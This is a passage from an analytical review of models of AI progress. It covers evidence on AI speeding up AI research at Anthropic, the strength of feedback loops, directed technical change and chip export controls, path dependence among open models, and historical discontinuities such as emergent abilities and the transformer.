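The same capability record gives an r well above or well below 1, depending on a number that developers mostly keep secret. The conversion is also uncertain and relies on the kind of public estimates that Kaplan criticises. If computing power grew more slowly than those estimates imply, each doubling corresponded to more points, and the efficiency gains in the first two rows are too large.

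Kaplan's account makes a high r more plausible, but Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. If developers found better algorithms by running far more experiments, research effort grew faster too, which would lower r again.

### Anthropic's second speed-up

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

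Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

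Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

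The shape of the acceleration is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a one-off rise when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a one-off rise alone, without the steeper line.

### How much of it did AI cause?

METR's staff guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though they think other factors played a larger part in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

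The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once.

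That would fit the 1.4 figure for all developers, since the earlier trend for that group already includes OpenAI's gains. But it can't easily explain OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and began to fall much faster in 2026, long after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, but it could have been larger training runs or more code in the training data instead of help from AI.

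Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but attributes much of it to more computing for experiments. A company has a reason to buy more of this computing when its researchers become more productive. In the paper's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling the pace through labour alone would have required effective labour to reach 3.5 times its earlier trend. If computing for experiments also doubled relative to trend, twice the trend level of labour would have been enough. With the extra computing included, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

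The correction matters because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the extra computing. AI may well have been the reason for buying more computing, but that effect is part of the slower economic loop.

The formula from the start of this section gives a rough idea of how strong the feedback would have to be to produce a lasting twofold speed-up. If AI caused all of the speed-up, the loop strength would be 0.5. If AI caused 80 per cent of it, measured logarithmically, AI's effect would be 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold, and the loop strength would be 0.4. If AI caused half, its effect would be 1.4-fold and the loop strength would be 0.3. All three values are below 1, as is the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues got from staff reports. A loop strength of 0.5 corresponds to about 8 per cent more research effort per ECI point, which is below the threshold of about 15 per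 cent.

These figures assume that the loop's strength is constant and that progress has settled at its new pace. If the loop is still getting stronger, its current strength could be higher. The figures are also not much more reliable than the staff reports they seem to support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and wording.

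### A forecast of acceleration

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare the scenario with METR's figures. They calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario.

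This is a success for a feedback model, since simple extrapolation in early 2025 gave no reason to expect a further acceleration. But this success depends on METR's guess of 80 per cent. With Tadepalli's lower share, the AI-driven speed-up would be less than 1.4-fold, and actual progress might still be behind the scenario.

The group hadn't relied on its own scenario either. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had more recently given only a 50 per cent chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues call the size of the acceleration very unexpected, and they all now expect AI to reach that milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

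### Which models the record favours

Measured AI capability fits worst with forecasts that assume one constant rate of progress, and with the idea that capability growth peaked in 2024. It is also evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if more research labour has already made progress about twice as fast, a shortage of computing can't be making extra labour useless. This would rule out the near-zero elasticity in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. But the evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computing for experiments also grew, because the extra labour then had more experiments to work with. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing could still become a bottleneck later.

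Semi-endogenous growth theory still fits loosely. Research effort and AI capability have risen together, but the theory's parameters seem to have changed when reasoning models arrived. A model of trial and error in a design with one dominant bottleneck allows for such a change, but it couldn't have predicted when the change would happen.

Feedback from AI is the best available explanation for at least part of the speed-up since late 2025. The data don't yet show whether it is strong enough to sustain itself, because three quite different processes can produce a doubling:

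- **A one-off gain in research effort.** If λ and β are both 1 and research effort normally triples each year, a sudden doubling of effort doubles the pace of software progress at first. The pace then falls to 1.4 times normal after six months and 1.2 times after a year, as ideas get harder to find.
- **A loop strength of about 0.5.** The pace stays at twice its old level for as long as outside inputs keep growing.
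- **A loop strength above 1.** The pace keeps rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, which makes a single one-off gain a less likely explanation, although several such gains in a row would look the same as continuous feedback. It will take longer to distinguish a steady doubling from a pace that is still rising, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough to include both. Every developer has also kept adding computing power throughout, so no period in the record shows what AI-assisted research can achieve with fixed hardware.

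## Can the models say which direction AI will take?

The idea production function represents technology as a single number, A, so it can describe how fast AI improves but not what improves. Two developers could both triple their algorithmic efficiency in a year, one using methods that need huge training runs and the other using methods that suit small ones. Their systems might also be good at different things. A theory of direction has to explain which methods developers work on and which abilities improve.

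### Why cheap computing attracts research

Economists study the direction of innovation under the name *directed technical change*. *Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, 2002) assumes that researchers work on whatever pays best, which depends on two forces. The *price effect* favours inventions that help scarce inputs, because the goods those inputs produce are expensive. The *market-size effect* favours inventions that work with abundant inputs, because there is more for the invention to improve.

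Suppose translation software can be made either by linguists who write rules by hand or by developers who train a model with a lot of computing. At first, a 10 per cent improvement in either method is worth $10 million a year. Then the supply of computing quadruples, while the number of linguists stays the same. An improvement in training now applies to four times as much computing, but what each unit of computing produces is worth less because there is more of that output. How much less depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and linguists.

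| σ | Market size | Value of what a unit of computing produces | Value of a 10% improvement in training, if the same improvement in rules is still worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1/16 | $2.5 million |
| 1 | 4 times | 1/4 | $10 million |
| 2 | 4 times | 1/2 | $20 million |
| 4 | 4 times | 1/1.4 | $28 million |

When σ is above 1, the market-size effect dominates, and cheap computing draws research towards methods that use a lot of it. If σ is high enough (above 2 in a simple version of the model), this research eventually makes a unit of computing more valuable than it was when computing was scarce. Acemoglu uses the same reasoning to explain why new technology has favoured skilled workers for decades as their numbers grew, and why the inventions of the early industrial revolution favoured unskilled workers.

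Language technology moved from handwritten rules to large training runs as computing got cheaper, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the same shift would have happened if training were simply the better method. For AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ between researchers and computing were 2.58 and roughly zero. More computing would push research towards methods that use it heavily if the first estimate is right, and towards making each researcher more productive if the second is.

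### What happens if computing stops growing?

Recent algorithms have saved a larger proportion of computing at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, P = min(A, T) × T, in which this dependence on scale matters most when a developer's training computing, T, stops growing. In the table, A and T both triple each year for three years, and then only A keeps growing.

| Year | A | T | Performance if P = A × T | Performance if P = min(A, T) × T |
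|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 729 | 729 |
| 4 | 81 | 27 | 2,187 | 729 |
| 5 | 243 | 27 | 6,561 | 729 |

In the last column, performance stops at T². If AI did all the research but hardware stayed fixed, performance would reach the same limit. Performance in the first three years doesn't reveal this limit. If computing started to triple again after year 5, performance would rise ninefold a year for two years without any new algorithms, because existing algorithms that had gone unused would have enough computing to run.

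Today we have no store of unused algorithms that we know would lead to superintelligence if we had the computing to run them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody would gain by looking for such algorithms, and nobody could test them. Developers look for algorithms that suit the computing they have or expect to have soon.

Research may therefore favour methods that work best at large scale because developers keep scaling up. Suppose one research project would save 30 per cent of computing at any scale, while another would save nothing at today's scale but 60 per cent on training runs five times larger. A developer that expects five times as much computing next year should choose the second project, while one with fixed hardware should choose the first. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement on fixed computing may still be feasible, but only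 if research shifts towards methods that make better use of small training runs.

No one knows how well that would work. Gundlach and co-authors estimate that efficiency at small scale improved only 1.5-fold a year, but this could understate what is possible, because the richest developers had little reason to work on small models. But university researchers have had to work with little computing power for years, so small-scale efficiency hasn't been entirely neglected.

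### Chip controls as a test

American export controls come close to a natural experiment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. If the computing available to developers shapes the direction of their research, Chinese companies should have turned towards methods that need less of it.

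The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with 30.84 million hours on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek's engineers used lower-precision arithmetic, a more efficient form of attention (the operation that relates each word to the others), and a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network on each piece of text. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that plentiful computing power reduces the pressure to use it efficiently, and that DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't rely on simply using more of it.

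RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls this view flawed, because efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development. American companies had also been making smaller, cheaper models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google researchers had built very large mixture-of-experts models before the controls began, which supports RAND's point.

A comparison of two models can't settle the dispute, especially as some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. We would need to know whether Chinese developers moved towards efficient methods faster than American ones after 2022. Even if they did, the controls could have slowed their research while redirecting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans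 on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Developers' choices of method also affect which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capability into *narrow* capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, and *broad* capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew at a steady or falling rate.

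In this example, β is 1 and the feedback loop through narrow capability has a strength of 1.2, which is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms also raise broad capability, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of the next gain by 0.5 per cent. The table compares growth rates with those at the start.

| Total gain in efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of broad capability |
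|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6 times | 0.5 times |
| 100-fold | 2.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 1,000-fold | 4 times | 0.13 times |

In general, broad capability accelerates only if β × (loop strength − 1) is greater than the rate at which the effect fades. Here the first is 0.2 and the second is 0.5, so broad capability does not accelerate. Without fading, both kinds of capability would accelerate together.

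Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why the effect might fade. Developers may lack training data for many practical kinds of work. AI agents may also be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at finding breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. The division could also break down suddenly if a narrow system discovered such a breakthrough while trying to raise its scores.

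### Does the lead of mathematics and coding fit?

Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics, games and most programming. The cost of checking matters because AI learns these tasks by trial and error. If a program can check an answer for one cent, $1 million pays for 100 million attempts. If an expert needs an hour to check each answer, at $100 an hour, the same money pays for 10,000. If errors fall by a fifth each time the number of attempts doubles, as costs do on a typical experience curve, the cheaply checked task ends up with about a twentieth as many errors as the other.

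The evidence so far fits this pattern. The capability measures on which progress sped up in 2024 mostly cover mathematics and programming, and AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

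But this pattern could arise without a feedback loop. AI began to improve faster at mathematics and coding when it was still contributing little to AI research, and the ease of checking answers in those fields is enough to explain that. Companies can also earn a lot from AI that writes software, which is a market-size effect. The executives' answers may partly reflect slow adoption, and progress is more visible where tests are easy to mark. A better test of the narrow loop would compare skills that are equally easy to check but differ in how useful they are for AI research. If feedback matters, the more useful skills should improve faster.

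Some evidence also suggests that the boundary between narrow and broad capability is blurred. Good judgement about what to research is hard to check quickly. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

Easy checking also doesn't guarantee a strong loop. METR tested AI agents on making a small language model train faster, which can be checked by timing the training. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where it flattened may not mean much.

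### Early choices that are hard to undo

The direction of technology depends on past choices as well as current incentives, because past choices make later ones easier or harder. This is called *path dependence*. A technology may get ahead through a small accident and then attract more research because it is ahead. It may become so hard to leave that people keep it even when a better alternative exists, which is called *lock-in*.

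Suppose engineers have tuned their software for one neural network design until it uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity. A new design needs 30 per cent fewer calculations, but with untuned software it uses only 20 per cent of the chip's capacity. A training run that took 100 days with the old design would take 175 days with the new one. If tuning the new design would cost $50 million, a developer that spends $100 million a year on training would need 20 months to recover that from the savings. In the meantime, other people would keep improving the old design, and competitors could copy the new one without paying for the work.

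Hardware adds to the effect. Graphics chips happened to be good at the many simple multiplications that neural networks need. Designs that suited those chips were cheaper to develop, and manufacturers then built new chips to suit the designs. A theory of path dependence can explain why a design's lead grows, but not which design gets the lead first.

AI could weaken lock-in by reducing the cost of switching. If AI agents could do the $50 million of tuning for $5 million, the developer in the example would earn the money back in two months.

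### The family trees of open models

We can observe some of these choices on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Developers often *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees for the platform's 1.86 million models. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own.

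Laufer and colleagues compared models by the words in their published descriptions, such as licences, languages and tasks. Models with the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, because each model would have its own changes, so different developers must often have made the same ones. Models drifted towards permissive licences and English-only use, and their documentation got shorter.

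This is evidence that people don't adapt open models by blind trial and error. But the study measured what developers wrote about their models, not what the models could do. Some of the similarity may also come from standard templates and automatically generated text, which became more common over the generations.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, looked for models that redirected later work. For each of 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants, they counted the new models that appeared in the following 90 days:

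disruption index = (built on this model only − built on its parent only) / all models built on either or both

If developers build three later models on a given model alone, two on its parent alone and one on both, the given model's index is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The index is 1 if all the later models build on the given model alone, and −1 if they all build on its parent alone. The average was −0.53, and the largest group of models scored close to −1. Most models therefore did not redirect later development, which Wei and colleagues interpret as strong path dependence.

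The index overstates this. If developers build 50 models on a successful new model and 950 others on its very popular parent, the new model scores −0.9, even though 50 descendants in three months is a lot. The index also can't score base models, which have no parent and are the most likely to start a new direction. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures ancestry rather than changes in design or performance, and that the platform's records may omit links between major versions of the same model.

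Concentration does not prove lock-in either, since developers may build on a few base models because those are the best. To show lock-in, we would need a case where developers stayed with a base model because of the cost of switching, even though a better one was available.

### Which parts will matter later?

Another way to predict direction is to estimate which existing parts will be useful when people recombine them into future inventions. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied this with letters in words, ingredients in recipes, and development tools in software products. They defined a part's usefulness as the number of products people can make with it, given the other parts they have.

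In a kitchen with all 381 ingredients in the data, cayenne is more useful than cocoa, because it appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. In a kitchen with a third of the ingredients, cocoa is more useful, with about 86 possible recipes to cayenne's 40. Recipes with cayenne average 10.6 ingredients and those with cocoa average 7.2, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack something a cayenne recipe needs.

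This follows from a general rule that parts belonging to complicated products tend to become more important over time. When the number of available parts doubles, the number of possible two-part products containing a given part roughly doubles, but the number of ten-part products containing it rises about 500-fold. In the data, letters hardly changed rank, ingredients changed moderately, and software tools changed a lot. Choosing software tools for immediate usefulness gave about ten times as many products at first as choosing for the long term, but far fewer later.

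By this logic, a memory system for AI agents might look unimportant until developers also had reliable planning and good tools for the agents. Fink and colleagues can estimate a part's future usefulness from the products that people can already make. But they treat all products as equally valuable, and they tested the method on finished lists of words, recipes and software, while no such list exists for AI.

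### Predicting the next combination

In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which technologies inventors would combine. They trained a language model on patents and treated the patent office's technology codes as extra words in its vocabulary, so the model learned which language surrounds each code. If inventors begin to describe two technologies in similar terms, the researchers expect someone to combine them.

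In the strictest test, the researchers used patents from 2019 to 2023 to rank pairs of codes that had never appeared together, then checked which pairs inventors combined in 2024. A pair counted as combined only if its codes appeared together much more often than chance would predict. Given one such pair and one other pair, the model ranked the combined pair higher about 94 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, which is about 25 times larger, did so about 85 per cent of the time. The paper gives inconsistent dates for the patents used in fine-tuning, but all are before 2024.

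A score of 94 per cent is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because only about one pair in 20,000 counted as a new combination. A model with that score might, for example, catch 80 per cent of the new combinations while wrongly flagging 9 per cent of the other pairs. Only about one in 2,200 flagged pairs would then be a new combination. The flagged pairs could help a company decide where to look, but the company couldn't use them to predict what inventors will do next.

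Pairs of fields that inventors first combined in 2023 were already described in unusually similar language in 2006. This shows that inventors tend to combine related fields, but a similarity that is present 17 years early does little to predict when they will do so. Fenoaltea and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are broad and that they studied only pairs. They suggest that the method could work on scientific papers, which would be a better source for AI research than patents.

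Forecasts further ahead face another problem, because people turn finished inventions into parts for new ones. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, tested when this helps. They treated combinations of letters, ingredients or drugs as single new parts and calculated whether a random selection of parts would then yield more products. Most combinations didn't help, and among ingredients only 9,839 of 65 million did. In all three fields, about 97 to 99 per cent of the helpful combinations were themselves complete products. When they turned the best pair into a single part, 20 times in a row, the number of possible products increased between 2-fold and 28-fold.

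Each year's technologies will therefore depend partly on the previous year's. Fink and Teimouri think this helps to explain why long-term technology forecasts do so badly. If a forecaster could correctly name 60 per cent of the important new parts one generation ahead, and each later forecast depended on the previous one being right, only about 8 per cent would be correct after five generations. If each generation takes a year, accuracy would fall that far in five years, or in two and a half if AI doubles the pace of research.

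## Can the models predict sudden jumps?

Long-range forecasts can also fail because a technology suddenly leaves its old trend. A *discontinuity* is a jump in performance far above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for such jumps and measures each by how many years ahead of the old trend it was. Suppose a measure rose by 2 units a year until it reached 600, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

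AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. These thresholds are too high to be useful for AI, where even a one-year jump would be a big surprise. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than six times the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Two other patterns can look like a jump. In the table, a score starts at 100 and its old trend is 10 points a year.

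| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 190 |
| Jump in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 220 |
| Steeper slope after year 1 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 270 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 100 | 111 | 125 | 143 | 167 | 1,000 |

Measured only in years 0 and 4, the score would be about three years ahead of the old trend in all three cases, but the forecasts for year 9 are very different. After a jump, progress returns to its old rate, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead. Hyperbolic growth accelerates smoothly, without a jump, and reaches infinity in year 10.

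### What history shows

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Many of these trends were too noisy or too short to say clearly what should have come next, so the researchers also judged which jumps were *robust*, meaning well outside any plausible continuation. Ten events caused robust jumps of at least a century, including these six:

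| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
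| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Many of the jumps were in narrow features that few people were trying to maximise. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 discontinuities for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for all other measures. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

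Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it.

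Large robust jumps were rare, at about one per thousand years of trend data, but they accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. At that rate, someone who followed 100 separate measures for ten years would still expect to see one large jump, so a large jump on a single test is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

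Two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the current wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered two years.

The results also depend on which curve we extend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had 11 discontinuities if we expect linear or exponential growth, and none if we expect hyperbolic growth. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

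### Why growth models miss jumps

In the idea production function, a tenfold overnight increase in research effort would make A grow faster but would not immediately change its level. The equation can therefore produce a sudden change in the slope of A, but not a jump in A itself. With sparse data, a change in slope can look like a jump. In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation of AI research initially makes software progress eight times as fast. Someone who measured software once a year would record eight years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year, a discontinuity of up to seven years.

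Constant elasticities also rule out thresholds. If 1 per cent more research effort always raises the rate of discovery by the same percentage, a little more effort can never suddenly make a large difference.

The equation also averages over many discoveries. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent contributions with the same average size, and each typically varies by as much as that average. With 10,000 contributions, the total varies by about 1 per cent from year to year, with 100 it varies by 10 per cent, and with four by 50 per cent. So a smooth curve that describes a whole economy well may poorly describe a field in which a few discoveries matter most.

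*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that jumps should be rare in fields where people already work hard to improve the overall result. Such a field consists of many subproblems. If they are complements, a breakthrough on one has little effect because the others limit the overall result. If they are substitutes, the overall result is a sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel. The paper makes an exception for a paradigm shift big enough to replace the subproblems with new ones. The argument is also weak when a single subproblem dominates, as in the trial-and-error designs whose cost fell in steps.

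### Thresholds

A new technology that overtakes an old one doesn't necessarily cause a jump. If planes had been able to cross the Atlantic from the start, the record speed for a crossing would have begun to rise faster when they overtook ships, but it wouldn't have jumped. But a plane could only set the record if it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time one could, in 1919, planes had been getting faster for 16 years, and the first crossing was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Smooth improvements in speed and range had produced a jump in the record.

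Automation can work in the same way. Suppose AI agents do a research job 30 times as fast as a person, but make too many mistakes for anyone to rely on them. If their error rate falls steadily, the job becomes 30 times as fast almost at once when the rate gets low enough. How much this speeds up research depends on the other jobs. In the table, a project consists of ten jobs that take people equally long and must be done one after another.

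| Jobs done by AI | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the project | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 30 |

Automating the first job speeds up research by about 11 per cent, while automating the last nearly quadruples its speed. Automating one job a year would therefore end in a sudden acceleration. A model could in principle predict this, but only if it listed the jobs and the error rate each one can tolerate. The idea production function combines all of this into research effort.

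Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile. An unpowered missile has to be very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who followed the trend in rocket speed could have predicted a jump in the speed of long-range weapons.

### Growth spurts

For the growth spurts that occur when AI can improve only one part of training, Cunningham and colleagues use an equation in which A₂ is the efficiency of that part and A₁ that of the rest:

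1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 1 per cent times that part's share of total computing cost. This share is the elasticity, and it shrinks as the part improves.

Suppose that training takes 100 units of computing and that AI can improve the part that takes 99 of them. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the feedback loop would have a strength of 1.5 if this part were the whole process. Progress accelerates by itself until the improvable part takes 4 units, which is 80 per cent of the new total of 5. Training is then 20 times as efficient as at the start. After that, growth slows, and the total gain can never exceed 100-fold because the other part still takes 1 unit. If each part had taken 50 units at the start, progress would never have accelerated by itself, and the gain could not have exceeded twofold.

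A model with constant elasticities can't produce this pattern, because a loop that starts above the threshold stays above it forever. Someone who fitted such a model during the spurt would predict infinite efficiency. If AI later learned to improve the other part too, a second spurt would follow, and overall efficiency might rise in steps. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most.

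### A simulation of random research

*Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with many such bottlenecks. It works as follows:

1. The program generates research projects at random. Each is a list of tasks of various types, and harder projects need more tasks of more types.
2. A simulated civilisation works on the projects that it can do.
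3. Each finished project brings a random bonus, which makes some tasks faster and some new types of task possible.
4. The new abilities allow the civilisation to start further projects.

The number of finished projects usually grew exponentially or faster. In some runs it followed a clear exponential trend and then shot up almost vertically. In the same simulations, the share of tasks that research had made faster rose from 0 to 100 per cent in a "jumpy but more or less linear march". The same history can therefore look explosive by one measure and roughly linear by another, partly because a percentage can't exceed 100.

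The author at first thought that growth took off when almost every task had become possible, as in the table of ten jobs above. But in later runs, growth took off even when a substantial share of tasks could never improve. The author had no explanation, had looked at only a handful of runs, and worried that the results depended on hastily chosen probability distributions. In the simulation, every project has just one list of tasks, so researchers can't work around a bottleneck. The simulation is a source of hypotheses, and nobody has fitted it to data.

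### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors at Google reported that language models had *emergent abilities*, which were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. The jumps were related to size rather than time, but developers were making models much bigger every year, so many people expected each generation to gain new abilities suddenly.

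In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors at Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, for example by counting a ten-step answer as correct only if every step was right.

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with all ten steps right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy on each step can improve steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

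Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and co-authors found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that gave partial credit. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan and co-authors showed that many apparent jumps follow a smooth S-curve that researchers can predict from weaker models. Charlie Snell and co-authors fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would learn it without fine-tuning, but this worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much computation. Many of these jumps are therefore predictable over a short range, if someone has already chosen the task and measured it finely enough.

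A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter, because a person who needs a correct proof or a working program has little use for one in which only nine of ten steps are correct.

### The transformer

The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. On a standard English-to-German translation test, the best score had risen from about 21 in 2014 to about 26 in early 2017. The transformer scored 28.4, a single jump equal to about a year of progress at the earlier rate.

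The saving in computing was larger. A small transformer beat the previous record with about a twenty-third of the training computing. But the record belonged to an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose answers are combined, which uses a lot of extra computing for a little more accuracy. The small transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the best single network, so the size of the jump in efficiency depends on which older system we compare it with.

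There was no broad index of AI capability in 2017. The closest substitute is an estimate by Ho and colleagues, in their study of algorithmic progress, that the transformer improved language models as much as using 3 to 46 times as much computing would have. Algorithmic progress usually has the effect of nearly tripling computing each year, so the transformer was equivalent to between one and almost four years of progress. This is a real jump by the standards of AI, but far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years.

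Much of the transformer's benefit also arrived later, because its advantage over older designs grew with scale and developers took years to build the very large models in which it mattered most. A sudden discovery can therefore produce a gradual rise in capability if using it fully requires more computing power than anyone has yet.

### Reasoning models

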